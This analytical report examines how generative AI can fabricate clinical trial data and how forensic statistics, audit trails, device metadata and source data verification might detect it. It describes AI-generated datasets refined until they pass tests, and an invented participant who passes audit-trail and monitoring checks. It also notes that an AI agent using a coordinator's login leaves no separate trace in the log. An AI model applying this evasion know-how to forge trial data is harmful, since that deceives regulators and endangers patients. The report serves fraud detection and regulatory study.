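In 2023, a group of ophthalmologists reported that GPT-4 could invent a dataset to support a false conclusion. Their follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, 2025), is the most direct test of whether forensic checks can detect generated data. In November 2024, the group used GPT-4o to make 12 datasets for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease, and ran 304 tests on them.

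The tests found 103 signs of fabrication, about a third of the total. Some were basic mistakes, such as names that didn't fit the patient's sex, visits on weekends and ages that didn't match the dates of birth. Others were statistical. Final digits repeated in patterns, some variables had oddly shaped distributions, and measurements that should have moved together were almost unrelated.

Taloni's group then built a customised version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding these mistakes, made 12 more datasets, and ran the tests again.

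| | First 12 datasets | 12 refined datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fabrication in 304 tests | 103 (33.9%) | 14 (4.6%) |
| Datasets that passed as authentic | Not reported | 4 |

Four of the 12 refined datasets passed every test, while the other eight still showed a suspicious distribution or some other problem. Genuine data might do no better, because they also fail tests sometimes. If every test had a false alarm rate of 5%, 304 tests on data from real patients would produce about 15 signs of fabrication, one more than the refined datasets had. With about 25 tests per dataset, only three or four of 12 genuine datasets would pass every test. Some tests would raise fewer false alarms, because a real clinic will seldom get a patient's sex wrong. Still, on these figures, a pass would hardly change the odds that a dataset was real.

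The refined datasets were checked with the same tests that had guided their design, so the experiment doesn't show that they would pass tests their makers hadn't seen. But real forgers would also know the standard tests, because statisticians publish them. The datasets were also simple. According to Igiogbe, people had helped the model distribute the variables, and a real trial has many more variables.

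### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones in September 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. They wanted openly synthetic data for research and were not studying fraud. Each model received summary figures for 12 variables from 1,000 real Japanese patients with broken hips and produced a table of 1,000 imaginary patients. The instructions called for plausible relationships between variables but included no correlations.

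The averages ranged from fair to nearly perfect. The relationships were worse:

| Pair of measurements | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Independence in daily life at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Days until surgery and days until rehabilitation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

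Patients who stay longer in hospital get more rehabilitation, but this relationship was almost absent from Claude's table. The table also listed 24 patients as having more rehabilitation than they could have received during their stay, even at the highest daily amount that Japanese insurance covers.

A monitor's chance of noticing generated data depends on the number of patients. If the real correlation between rehabilitation and length of stay is 0.73 and a site reports 0.41, the difference becomes statistically significant at about 20 patients. If the site reports Gemini's figure of 0.84, it takes about 50. GPT's correlation for independence was 0.26 where the real one was 0.36. That difference would take more than 300 patients to become significant, and few sites enrol that many.

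Gemini's averages, by contrast, were too close to the real ones. They differed by about 0.001 standard deviations, whereas two genuine samples of 1,000 patients would typically differ by about 0.036. A table that agrees too well with published figures is suspicious in the same way as treatment groups that are too similar, but to test for this, the analyst has to guess which figures the forger copied.

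Momosaki and colleagues used each model once and corrected nothing, so their results probably understate what a persistent forger could do. The models they tested, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash, are also not from their makers' strongest lines. A forger could give a model the correlations, which a dishonest clinic could calculate from its own patients' records. Their experiment shows that models still get relationships between variables wrong on the first attempt. Taloni's experiment showed how much a round of corrections can improve a table, and nothing in the newer results suggests that corrections would help these models less.

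### Images and molecular data

Many trials rely on scans and photographs, which used to be harder to fake than numbers. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o. A day later Taloni, Taloni and colleagues (2025), in *AI deepfake*, asked the generator for a photograph of a healthy retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The picture looked real at first glance, but the background was too smooth, blood vessels crossed in unnatural places, and some changed width abruptly.

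The team then gave the model a real photograph of a 49-year-old woman's retina and asked for something as similar as possible. The result was better, with the deeper blood vessels in place and a layout compatible with normal anatomy. This is weaker evidence than the tests on tables, because the team judged two pictures it knew were generated and did not ask specialists to pick them out from a mixed set.

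A forger in an eye trial would also need more than one convincing picture per participant. Each retina has its own pattern of vessels, which changes little over the years, so a participant with ten visits needs ten photographs of recognisably the same eye, with the disease developing at a believable rate. Taloni and colleagues note that the software could make similar images but not exact copies. Image models may well overcome this limit, but the forger would still have to keep each series consistent with the same patient's vision tests.

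Molecular data are a different case because each sample contains so many numbers. Bradshaw and Payne started with gene-copy measurements for 17,156 genes in each of 100 real tumour samples and added 50 fake samples. They made the fakes by generating random numbers, by shuffling real values between patients, or by taking a real sample and replacing its values a tenth at a time with software estimates. They trained five machine-learning programs on half of the samples, labelled real or fake, and tested them on the other half.

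The programs' average accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%. The low end is worse than always answering "real", which would be right 67% of the time. Shuffled values were the hardest to spot, and the best program reached only 74% on them. When Bradshaw and Payne replaced the gene measurements with counts of the digits after the decimal point, accuracy rose to between 82% and 100%.

The samples built from estimates kept correlations between genes almost intact, so an analyst who checked a few pairs would have found nothing odd. Yet four of the five programs identified every one of these samples. Data can have the right relationships and still carry traces of how someone made them, which a program can learn to detect.

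But the programs were first trained on labelled fakes made by the same method as the ones they were tested on. A regulator that receives a suspicious file has no set of known fakes by the same forger. None of the fakes came from modern generative AI, so the high scores are evidence that such a detector can work, but little evidence of how well it would do against today's models.

### What remains hard to fake

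Forging data gets harder as the number of measurements that have to fit together grows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, while forty variables recorded at ten visits make 400 columns and almost 80,000 pairs. Most of these pairs are of no interest, but the forger doesn't know which ones an analyst will check. Relationships can also involve three or more variables, as when a drug upsets the liver only in older patients who drink.

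Long follow-up adds to the problem. Real patients miss appointments, move away, start other medicines and sometimes die, and the measurements before and after each event should reflect it. The neurologist in Almelo had to account for more than 3,500 visits.

A sponsor that invented a whole trial would also need to invent differences between sites, such as nurses rounding their readings at one hospital, slow summer recruitment at another, and older patients at a third. Comparing sites is a weak way to detect this kind of fraud. De Viron and colleagues advise using their method in trials with at least five sites, and warn that it may miss a problem that affects more than 20% of the data, because the false data then become part of what counts as normal.

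In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the drug, so a forger at a single site cannot reliably reproduce the difference between the drug and placebo groups. Suppose that a drug gives headaches to 30% of the people who take it, against 20% on placebo. An honest site with 438 patients split evenly would record about 66 headaches in the drug group and 44 in the placebo group. A forger could match the total of 110 but, not knowing who received the drug, would end up with about 55 in each group. The trial's statisticians can see this once they know who received what. A better generator would not help the forger, but learning the allocation would, and at a small site chance could blur the difference between forged and real data.

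Much of the evidence that regulators receive has none of these protections. A laboratory test of a device may involve a few dozen animals, a small number of measurements and one firm. A bioequivalence study usually takes place at one site, and drug concentrations in the blood follow equations that pharmacologists have used for decades. Such data are easy to generate and contain little that a statistical test could check. FDA and EMA have also found fabrication by whole laboratories in these kinds of study.

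### Does AI help the detectors more?

Robert Califf's argument that AI would make cheating easy to find has some merit. Software can search old reports for copies, run hundreds of tests on every site every week, and analyze the notes as well as the numbers. De Viron and colleagues consider the cost trivial compared with that of human checks, and think sites may cheat less if they know somebody is looking.

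Screening has progressed much further for published papers than for patients' data. One popular tool, the GRIM test, checks whether an average is arithmetically possible. If 30 patients each give their pain a whole-number score, the average can be 3.47, which is 104 divided by 30, but it cannot be 3.48. The test can catch someone who invents the average, but not someone who generates the 30 patients and calculates the average from their scores. A July 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, describes several such tools but concludes that automated detection largely misses fabricated clinical data, because the data can be statistically plausible and contain nothing that would trigger a warning.

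A forger can also use the detectors. Anyone can download the standard tests, and, as Igiogbe points out, an AI system could run them on its own output and fix whatever fails. It can repeat this hundreds of times before it submits anything. The regulator sees only the final version, and has to set its threshold high enough that it rarely accuses honest laboratories.

The regulator has some advantages over the forger. It holds data the forger has never seen, from other sites and other companies' submissions, and it need not publish every test it uses. It can also retest old reports, which the forger can no longer change. If someone invents a better test in 2029, FDA can run it on reports from 2026. That will expose some frauds that get through today, although by then doctors may have been using the product for three years.

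## What does an audit trail prove?

Statistical tests examine the values in a file. An audit trail records how those values got there: who entered each one, when, and what anyone changed afterwards. A forger who gets every average and correlation right still has to enter the data into a system where the computer, not the forger, writes this log. The log is strong evidence of what people did at the keyboard, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the clinic.

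### What the rules require

The US rule is part 11 of title 21 of the federal regulations, which FDA published in 1997 so that companies could keep electronic records instead of paper ones. It covers any record that another FDA regulation requires if the record is electronic, so it applies to instrument files at a contract laboratory as well as to trial databases. Section 11.10(e), in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure audit trails that "independently record the date and time of operator entries and actions", so the computer has to supply the time. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the company has to keep the trail as long as the record and let FDA copy it.

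Other paragraphs of section 11.10 deal more directly with whether a record is genuine. Paragraph (h) requires checks on devices such as terminals, where appropriate, to determine whether the source of an input is valid. Paragraph (j) requires written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures, to deter falsification. But a terminal check can only show that an entry came from an approved computer, which a dishonest employee would be using anyway. The policies may deter some people, but they produce no evidence that a record is genuine.

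FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) interprets 11.10(e) more fully. The trail must include the user, the date and time, the old value and the new value, and should include the reason for a change where there is one. Systems have to log deliberate actions such as saving or submitting, but not every keystroke. If an automatic check prompts a correction, the trail should contain the original answer, the prompt and the correction.

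The same document repeats a 2003 policy under which FDA uses "enforcement discretion" over specific part 11 requirements, including the one for time-stamped audit trails. A company can therefore decide, based on a documented risk assessment, to rely on another safeguard, as long as it still obeys the regulation that requires the record.

Section 6.2 of EMA's 2023 guideline is stricter. The log should cover each field separately, not a whole page at a time, and identify the user's role and organisation. Ordinary users should not be able to switch it off, and if an administrator does, the system should log that. Users should not be able to change the clock on the device they use to enter data. EMA also wants the whole trail to be exportable as a file that people can search for odd patterns across participants and sites.

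The international standard, E6(R3), has a new section on data governance that makes similar demands and also covers the creation of user accounts, changes to people's permissions, and steps in the workflow. According to Bregnhoj (2025), in slides on EMA's website, the new version redefines terms including "audit trail". The term now means metadata that allow "the appropriate evaluation of the course of events", and it covers both manual and automated actions.

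E6(R3) took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's edition. Its Annex 2, on trials that take place partly outside the clinic or draw on data from ordinary care, follows on 15 January 2027. FDA announced E6(R3) as final guidance on 9 September 2025 in the Federal Register (2025). The guidance is not binding, and ACRP's *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (2025) notes that the agency had set no date for US organisations to comply.

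| | Part 11 | FDA's 2024 guidance | EMA's 2023 guideline | E6(R3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Date and time of every entry, change and deletion | Adds the user, old value and new value | Adds the field and the user's role and organisation | Entries, changes and workflow steps, with user and time; also accounts and permissions |
| Reason for a change | Not mentioned | Where applicable | Where applicable | Where applicable |
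| Protection | "Secure" | Nobody should edit or disable it | Ordinary users cannot disable it; the system logs an administrator who does | Nobody disables it; rare edits need a log of their own |
| Review | FDA can read it | Periodic review "may be helpful" | Ongoing review, focused on critical data | Planned review, in proportion to risk |
| Force | Law, with enforcement discretion | Recommendation | What EU inspectors expect | In effect in the EU; recommendation in the US |

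The rules differ most on whether anyone has to read the log. This fits a difference in how the agencies inspect. EMA's inspections focus on systems and processes, while FDA's focus on checking the listed data in an application, according to an article by US and UK officials that Brennan (2020) reports on in *FDA, MHRA Officials Stress the Criticality of Data Integrity in Clinical Trials*.

EMA's guideline and E6(R3) cover only trials of medicines. Only part 11 applies to laboratory tests of devices, and it doesn't cover paper records. The photocopied worksheets at CCIC, the laboratory in Suzhou, had no audit trail because staff filled them in by hand.

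### A generated patient in the log

Suppose that a coordinator at a site in a blood-pressure trial wants to enrol one more participant than the clinic can find. The coordinator asks an AI model for a patient who meets the entry criteria, with a medical history, visit notes and readings that fall a little over a month. The coordinator puts the notes in a chart and types the values into the EDC system on the days when the visits should have happened. Participant 0417 does not exist, but the log would look something like this:

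| Time (UTC) | User | Field | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026, 09:14:22 | klane, coordinator | Week 0 systolic pressure | Empty | 142 | First entry |
| 3 March 2026, 09:14:31 | klane, coordinator | Week 0 diastolic pressure | Empty | 88 | First entry |
| 17 March 2026, 10:02:47 | klane, coordinator | Week 2 systolic pressure | Empty | 1360 | First entry |
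| 17 March 2026, 10:02:58 | klane, coordinator | Week 2 systolic pressure | 1360 | 136 | Typing error, after automatic range check |
| 31 March 2026, 09:40:05 | klane, coordinator | Week 4 weight (kg) | Empty | 81.4 | First entry |
| 2 April 2026, 15:21:10 | klane, coordinator | Week 4 weight (kg) | 81.4 | 84.1 | Digits swapped; corrected from chart after sponsor's query |
| 7 April 2026, 16:30:44 | dmoss, investigator | Weeks 0 to 4 | Unsigned | Signed | Investigator's approval |

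Every row in the audit trail complies with the rules. The row for the value 142 shows a named user with permission to enter it, a time from the system's clock and no earlier value. The value was also entered on the right day, because the coordinator waited until then to type it.

The record of the typing error also complies. It keeps the 1360 visible beside the correction, the prompt and the reason, as FDA recommends. The error even makes the forged data more believable, because real data contain mistakes.

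Under E6(R3), corrections should be supported by source records from around the time of the original entry. The weight correction has that support because the generated chart contains 84.1.

The investigator's signature also meets the requirements. The EMA treats it as documented confirmation that the data are accurate and original, among other things. But an investigator with 60 participants may not remember whether participant 0417 ever came in. At the Almelo centre in the European stroke trial, the neurologist who ran the site forged the data.

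The first row proves that somebody using the klane account entered 142 at 09:14 on 3 March. If the last column of values still matches the database, it also proves that nobody has changed the number since. Even this depends on the system working properly and on nobody sharing passwords. FDA says users should not share login details, but a log cannot show who was at the keyboard.

An audit trail also cannot show whether a person entered the data. If a study coordinator gave an AI agent their password and let it fill in a form, the trail would look the same as if the coordinator had filled it in. E6(R3) asks for automated actions to be included in the trail, and it defines a data originator as the person or system that data come from. But software that works through a person's account appears in the log as that person.

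### Changes and deletions

An audit trail doesn't expose participant 0417 because the false values are the first ones in the log. Tampering with a real patient's data is harder to hide. If a patient's blood pressure at week 4 was 151 and an employee of the sponsor changes it to 134, the log will contain both numbers, the employee's account and the date of the change, which may be months after the visit. The employee could avoid this only by tampering with the log itself.

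Audit trails can also clear honest people. Brennan describes an FDA inspection of an important double-blind study in which several participants seemed to have received the drug instead of the placebo, or the other way round. The reviewers told the company they had significant concerns about the data, but the audit trails later confirmed that everyone had received the correct treatment. In another case, system access logs showed that staff who should not have known participants' treatments had been able to open reports containing that information.

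Inspectors at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, have used records of changes in the same way. MHRA's *GCP Inspection Metrics 1st April 2015* (2017) describes a 2013 inspection of a trial in which participants kept electronic diaries of their doses and bleeding episodes. Site staff requested changes to what participants had reported, and the changes went into the study databases without adequate source data to support them. MHRA (2016) describes an inspection of another electronic reporting system, or possibly the same one, where trial coordinators were approving changes that only the investigator was allowed to approve. The agency graded the data-integrity findings critical in both accounts.

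In the best-known recent case, a log disappeared. Applied Therapeutics was seeking approval for govorestat, a treatment for galactosemia, a rare inherited metabolic disorder. The main evidence came from a study of 47 children, according to Fierce Biotech's *Applied Therapeutics' trial conduct scrutinized in FDA warning letter*. The children took tests to measure whether the drug worked, and some of the scores were in Q-global, a web-based system run by the education company Pearson.

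On 25 March 2024, FDA announced that it would inspect one of the study's sites. Two days later, a contractor working for Applied Therapeutics deleted electronic test data from Q-global for all 47 children, at every site, along with the audit trails. According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2024), the company said that the contractor had acted without consulting it and that it had recovered the data from a backup, except for 11 tests. The company said it also had PDF copies of the answers and paper copies of the score reports.

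This was not enough for FDA, which wrote that without the data in Q-global and the audit trails, it could not verify that the scores were accurate, consistent and complete, or judge the extent of any errors. A backup contains the final scores, but FDA also wanted to check how those scores were reached. The violation was of an older kind of rule, which requires sponsors to let FDA see, copy and verify a trial's records. FDA did not cite part 11 or accuse anyone of inventing scores.

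FDA refused to approve govorestat at about the same time. *Deleted Clinical Trial Data Derailed Applied Therapeutics’ Govorestat NDA*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, attributes the refusal partly to the deletion. A shareholder lawsuit followed, according to the law firm Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025).

The case shows how much weight regulators give to an audit trail and how easily one can be lost. EMA's guideline says the trail should be stored inside the system that holds the data. This lets a reader see a value and its history together, but anyone who can delete a whole study may be able to delete both. Applied Therapeutics promised FDA that contractors would no longer be able to delete files, and that it would back up electronic data itself. These measures protect against a careless contractor but not a dishonest sponsor, which is one reason EMA and E6(R3) say sponsors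 should not have exclusive control of trial data.

The letter also describes a mistake that no log of data entry would have caught. Between March and June 2021, the sites received bottles with the wrong strength on the label and gave children 80% of the protocol dose. If a nurse had recorded the intended dose on time and signed the entry properly, the entry would still have been wrong. The company learned of the error and told the sites in June 2021, but its report to FDA still listed the protocol doses instead of the doses the children had taken.

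### Clues in the timing

Someone who invents patients has no reason to delete the audit trail and may well want inspectors to read it, though the pattern of entries could reveal the fabrication. EMA says reviewers can look for signs of manipulation, including data entered at unexpected hours or dates, and for access by unauthorised people.

Odd entry times are the easiest clue to check. If a site's log shows a coordinator entering a morning visit at 23:40 or on a holiday, someone should ask why. The reason may be innocent, since busy clinics often record visits on paper and enter them in the evening. A forger can also avoid odd entry times by working in office hours. Entries that are always prompt might look strange at a site where the rest of the data arrive a week late.

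The speed of entry is more revealing, but only if staff enter readings as they take them. Suppose the protocol calls for three blood-pressure readings at least a minute apart, and the log shows that they were first entered nine seconds apart. Nobody could have entered those readings as they took them. If the site says it copied them from a chart, the speed means nothing, and the chart becomes the record to examine.

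The log may not be detailed enough for this test anyway. A system that follows FDA's guidance need not log keystrokes, so it may record only when someone pressed "save", and a page of 40 fields could have a single timestamp. EMA's demand for a record of each field helps, but it won't stop a forger whose software fills in the form and pauses for a minute between readings.

The number of corrections is another clue. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, a report on an observational study of an antibiotic, names fabrication as the highest risk to the study's data quality. It describes tests for sites where many patients joined on the same day, several patients had the same pattern of follow-up visits, or there were unusually few queries and gaps in the data.

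Suppose honest staff correct one field in every hundred, and each participant has 200 fields. A real participant's record then has about a 13% chance of containing no corrections, so one perfect record means little. For a site with ten real participants, the chance of no corrections at all is about two in a billion. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the true chance would be higher, but still tiny. A forger who knows this will add some mistakes, such as the 1360 in the log for participant 0417.

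A forger has much less control over systems that other people use. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that nearly all electronic health records log who opened them, when and from where, and what that person viewed, changed or printed. A real patient who comes to a hospital four times will have log entries from receptionists, nurses, doctors and laboratory staff. A participant's record that only one person ever opened, always on the day of a trial visit, would be hard to explain.

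Yet regulators know least about the logs in hospital record systems. FDA does not intend to assess these systems against part 11, which it applies only once the data reach the sponsor's EDC system. EMA's guideline covers them in proportion to risk. Under E6(R3), sponsors should consider whether such systems, including their audit trails, are good enough when they choose sites. *Is the Audit Trail Review required for Electronic Health Records?* reports that UK inspectors have found hospital systems with no audit trail, some with audit trails that nobody could open, and others in which users could delete and amend entries.

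A suspicious pattern is a reason to visit the site. *Investigating possible fraudulent activity at a research site* (Knott, Henderson and colleagues, 2015) lists the questions that their trials unit at Oxford would then ask, starting with whether the participants were real and whether they consented. Investigators can answer those two questions much better by talking to staff and participants and checking documents than by reading a log.

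### Does anyone read the logs?

Clues in an audit trail are useful only if someone looks for them. A trial with 500 participants and 200 fields each produces at least 100,000 rows before any corrections, so reviewers need software and some idea of what to look for. EMA and E6(R3) both allow them to focus on the data that matter most.

Inspectors' published findings suggest that many trials lack an adequate audit trail. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* (2025) covers trials run by doctors and hospitals rather than companies. The agency's inspectors found serious problems with audit trails. One trial had no adequate audit trail for part of its duration, some sites could not open the audit trail for their own data, and records of the sponsor's queries were missing. In other cases, people who should have had read-only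 access could change data, or a doctor leading the trial could edit data from other doctors' sites. Some teams kept data in Excel without assessing the risk that there would be no audit trail.

Company trials have had such problems too. FDAnews' *MHRA Flags Data Integrity, Recordkeeping in New GCP Inspection Report* says that MHRA carried out 102 inspections in the year to March 2016, and that its data-integrity findings included an audit trail without the necessary time stamps.

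These findings mostly concern missing or incomplete logs. The Danish agency says a review can uncover signs of data manipulation, but its account of what inspectors found in audit trails includes no invented patients. Reviews may rarely expose invented patients because there are few of them or because few people have looked, and the inspection reports don't show which.

FDA's position makes this harder to improve in the United States. FDA says that reviewing audit trails "may be helpful" but leaves the decision to the sponsor's own risk assessment, so a sponsor can choose never to open them. This is probably the weakest point in the American rules for catching a generated patient. Most modern systems already keep an audit trail, and reading it would cost far less than sending people to sites.

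### Typed entries and device feeds

The hardest clue to avoid leaving appears when the protocol requires a machine to send the data. If a blood-pressure monitor should transmit every reading to the database, a typed value of 142 stands out because the log lists a person as its source. EMA specifically mentions that reviewers can use the audit trail to find sites where staff don't use direct data capture even though the protocol calls for it.

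EMA uses "direct capture" for two different things. One is typing a value into an electronic form or diary without first writing it on paper. The coordinator who invented participant 0417 could claim to have done this. The other is a machine sending its measurements to the database automatically. Only the machine's feed provides evidence from a source other than the person entering the data.

For such feeds, EMA says that the data should come with metadata on the device, and suggests its identifier, its version, its firmware version (the software built into it) and its last calibration. The log entry then looks quite different:

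| | Typed entry | Device feed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the 142 | The klane account | Monitor with serial number 20731 |
| Times | When the coordinator saved it | When the monitor measured it and when the database received it |
| Device details | None, unless someone types them | Firmware version, last calibration |
| What a forger needs | A login | A monitor and somebody's arm, or software that can pass for the monitor |

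An inspector can check each detail against other records. The serial number should match a monitor that the sponsor delivered to that site, and the calibration date should match the calibrator's certificate. It would be close to proof of forgery if the manufacturer had not yet released the firmware version on 3 March, or if the same monitor had taken readings in two cities within the same hour.

But all of these details are short pieces of text, and a generator can produce a serial number as easily as a blood pressure reading. They are useful as evidence only if the database rejects readings from unregistered devices. FDA's 2024 guidance describes the right kind of link, a "direct, uninterruptable, and secure connection" from the device to a lasting database, with the time of the transfer recorded in the audit trail. The guidance does not specify how a sponsor should prove that the data source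 is a monitor. If the readings pass through a phone app, someone with the app's login details might be able to send invented ones.

A forger could also use a real monitor on the wrong person. The coordinator could wear the cuff and take the readings at each of participant 0417's visits. The serial number, firmware, calibration date and measurements would all be genuine. This works for one invented patient, but the readings for ten would all come from the same arm and might be suspiciously alike, as the drug curves were when contractors swapped volunteers' blood.

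The signal the monitor uses to calculate its result would be better evidence. But EMA lets sites discard that signal when the device's built-in processing can be validated, because keeping unprocessed data is not always feasible.

The main obstacle to keeping raw blood pressure data is probably that the monitor doesn't export the signal from the cuff, because its manufacturer had no reason to build that in. Storing the data would be easy. If a monitor samples the cuff pressure 100 times a second for 40 seconds, each reading produces 4,000 numbers. A trial with 500 participants, ten visits and three readings per visit would have 15,000 readings and 60 million numbers, which would take up about 120 megabytes, roughly as much as a short video.

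Forging the 4,000 numbers behind a blood pressure reading is much harder than forging only the result, such as 142 over 88. The pulses have to match the participant's heart rate and the final result, and they have to look like the same person's pulses at every visit. Generative software could probably learn to produce such signals too, given enough real examples, but an analyst would at least have something to test. EMA's general principle is that source data should undergo as little processing as possible, but in practice it lets the device's design determine how much processing that is.

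## Who compares the data with the original records?

An audit trail begins when someone enters a value, so a person has to check that value against the original chart or instrument file. The sponsor's monitors do this during a trial. A regulator's inspectors do it at a small number of sites, usually after the sponsor has applied for approval. The regulator's reviewers work only from what the sponsor submits, which in Europe usually doesn't include the patient-level tables.

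### What a monitor does at a site

A monitor works for the sponsor, or for a firm hired by the sponsor to run the trial, and visits each site from time to time. For decades, monitors spent much of each visit on source data verification (SDV), which means comparing values in the trial database with the original records.

In the blood-pressure trial, a monitor might arrive a few weeks after a participant's appointment. The monitor opens the chart, on paper or through a read-only login to the health record, and compares it with the electronic form. Both show a reading of 142 for the first visit, so the monitor marks the field as verified. The form has a weight of 81.4 kilograms, but the chart has 84.1. The monitor sends the site a query, the coordinator corrects the form, and the monitor marks that field as verified too. Under "100% SDV", the monitor repeats this for every field and every participant.

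Source data review is a separate task. The monitor reads the chart to check whether the participant met the entry criteria, signed the consent form before the first test and received the right dose, and whether the notes are good enough to support the data. Some of these answers have no matching field on the case report form.

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, cite an estimate that on-site monitoring devoted mainly to SDV takes up to 25% of a trial's cost. They worked on behalf of TransCelerate BioPharma, a non-profit organisation whose members are drug companies. To find out what this spending achieves, they analysed 1,168 completed studies by 53 sponsors, using records from Medidata, which supplies EDC software.

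Of all the values that sites entered, 3.7% later changed. Automatic checks, such as a warning that a blood pressure of 1360 is impossible, led to changes in 1.4% of all values. Reviews by data managers, doctors and statisticians led to changes in 1.2%, and source data verification (SDV) in 1.1%.

The software doesn't record why someone corrected a value, so Sheetz and colleagues had to infer it from the timing. They attributed a correction to SDV if it was made between a monitor's query and its resolution, or shortly after a monitor had checked the visit if no other query explained it. This method probably overstates how many corrections came from SDV. TransCelerate had already argued for less SDV, and an overestimate would weaken that argument, so the low figure is more believable.

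A low correction rate can still matter. In a trial with 500 participants and 200 fields each, correcting 1.1% of the 100,000 values means 1,100 corrections. Sheetz and colleagues could not separate the important fields from the trivial ones, so the average doesn't show how many corrections affected a trial's main result.

Monitors seemed more useful for finding what was missing. In a typical study, sites entered 7.5% of adverse events (harmful or unwanted medical events during a trial) within a day of a monitor's check of the relevant visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious events the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have reported some of these anyway. But software can't detect an unreported migraine, although it can prompt a nurse for a blood pressure reading that the protocol requires.

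Eight member companies also supplied the results of their own audits, which produced 1,376 major or critical findings over 29 months. They linked 11% of these to source data verification and 39% to source data review. Monitors who completed every check had apparently overlooked problems that a careful reader of the charts might have noticed.

### Six million dollars to change 1,234 values

The I-SPY COVID trial, which tested treatments for severe COVID-19, gave researchers an unusual chance to measure what SDV adds. Monitors could not visit hospitals during the pandemic, so the trial relied on a short daily checklist, central review of the data and, at 15 sites by the end, automatic transfer of laboratory results and medicines from the health record to the trial database. After the treatment groups had closed, one of the funders insisted on extensive SDV.

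*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors checked the data of 333 of the 1,111 patients, and that their work led to changes in 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%. No patient's outcome changed from "died" to "recovered" or the reverse. The date of recovery changed in nine cases, typically by two days, and monitors found two adverse events that nobody had recorded. The checking took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $5,000 for each value changed.

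Abbasi and colleagues ran the trial, so they had some interest in showing that its data were sound. Their design may also explain part of the result. Transferring a laboratory value automatically from the health record to the database prevents typing errors, and a monitor who verifies that value is comparing a copy with its original.

Monitors changed 0.36% of values in I-SPY COVID, but the share that was wrong may be larger. A 2024 review, *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, found no absolute measure of SDV's accuracy in the literature. If monitors notice only half of all discrepancies, the trial's true error rate would be twice as high, though still below 1%.

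### A randomised comparison of more and less monitoring

The best evidence on how much monitoring a trial needs comes from ADAMON, a German study that assigned sites at random to heavier or lighter monitoring. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, describe how it worked. They recruited 213 sites from 11 trials without commercial sponsors. At 104 sites, monitors confirmed that every participant existed and had consented, and then did full SDV on all of them. At the other 109, monitors followed a lighter plan that depended on the trial's risk:

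| | Extensive monitoring | Lighter plan, intermediate risk | Lighter plan, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants exist and have consented | All | All | All those recruited by the time of the visit |
| Key data | All participants | At least 20%, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems | At least 20% |
| Full SDV | All participants | One participant | None |
| Visits | As many as full checking required, at least one a year | At least one a year, or three at sites with problems | One |

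Sites under extensive monitoring had 2.1 times as many visits as other sites, and monitors spent 2.7 times as long there. Pairs of independent auditors, who did not know which monitoring plan a site had followed, then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They looked for serious failures in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the main outcome, and reporting of serious adverse events.

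The auditors found at least one such failure in 996 patients (62%). Brosteanu and colleagues had expected 5% to 10%. The rate ranged from 18% to 99% depending on the trial, and they attribute some of this to complicated or needlessly specific protocols. The rate was almost the same under the two monitoring plans. Given the study's confidence interval, extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a failure by about 8 percentage points at most.

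ADAMON is strong evidence against checking every field, at least in academic trials of low or intermediate risk, but much weaker evidence about fabrication. Its auditors looked for broken rules, and a well-forged patient record follows the rules. Both monitoring plans also kept the check most likely to expose an invented patient, which is confirming that the person exists. ADAMON does not justify ending site visits, because it never tested doing so.

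### Why sponsors now check less

Regulators had encouraged sponsors to cut back on these checks before ADAMON's results came out. In 2013 the FDA recommended that monitors concentrate on critical data for a sample of participants, and the EMA published a paper on risk-based quality management. The 2016 revision of the ICH standard for clinical trials encouraged central monitoring, according to *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, an analysis of 159 trials. Under this approach the sponsor ranks the data and sites by risk, reviews incoming data remotely, and sends monitors to sites where something looks wrong.

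Reducing source data verification (SDV) saves a lot of money and probably loses little accuracy. The 2024 review of SDV criticizes sponsors for reducing it without knowing how many critical problems it would have caught. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to full SDV, because nobody has measured what full SDV misses. In one cancer trial that Sheetz and colleagues cite, monitors checked all the data and still failed to identify four ineligible patients who had been enrolled.

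A monitor who checks only a sample of participants can still have a good chance of selecting an invented one. If a site has 20 participants, five of them invented, and a monitor checks four at random, the chance that at least one of the four is invented is about 72%. The difficulty is then recognizing from the chart that the participant was invented.

### When the chart is false too

Participant 0417, the generated patient in the audit-trail example, would easily pass source data verification (SDV). The coordinator typed the form from the generated chart, so the two agree. Software can also write cleaner notes than a tired doctor, so the monitor may leave with a good impression of the site.

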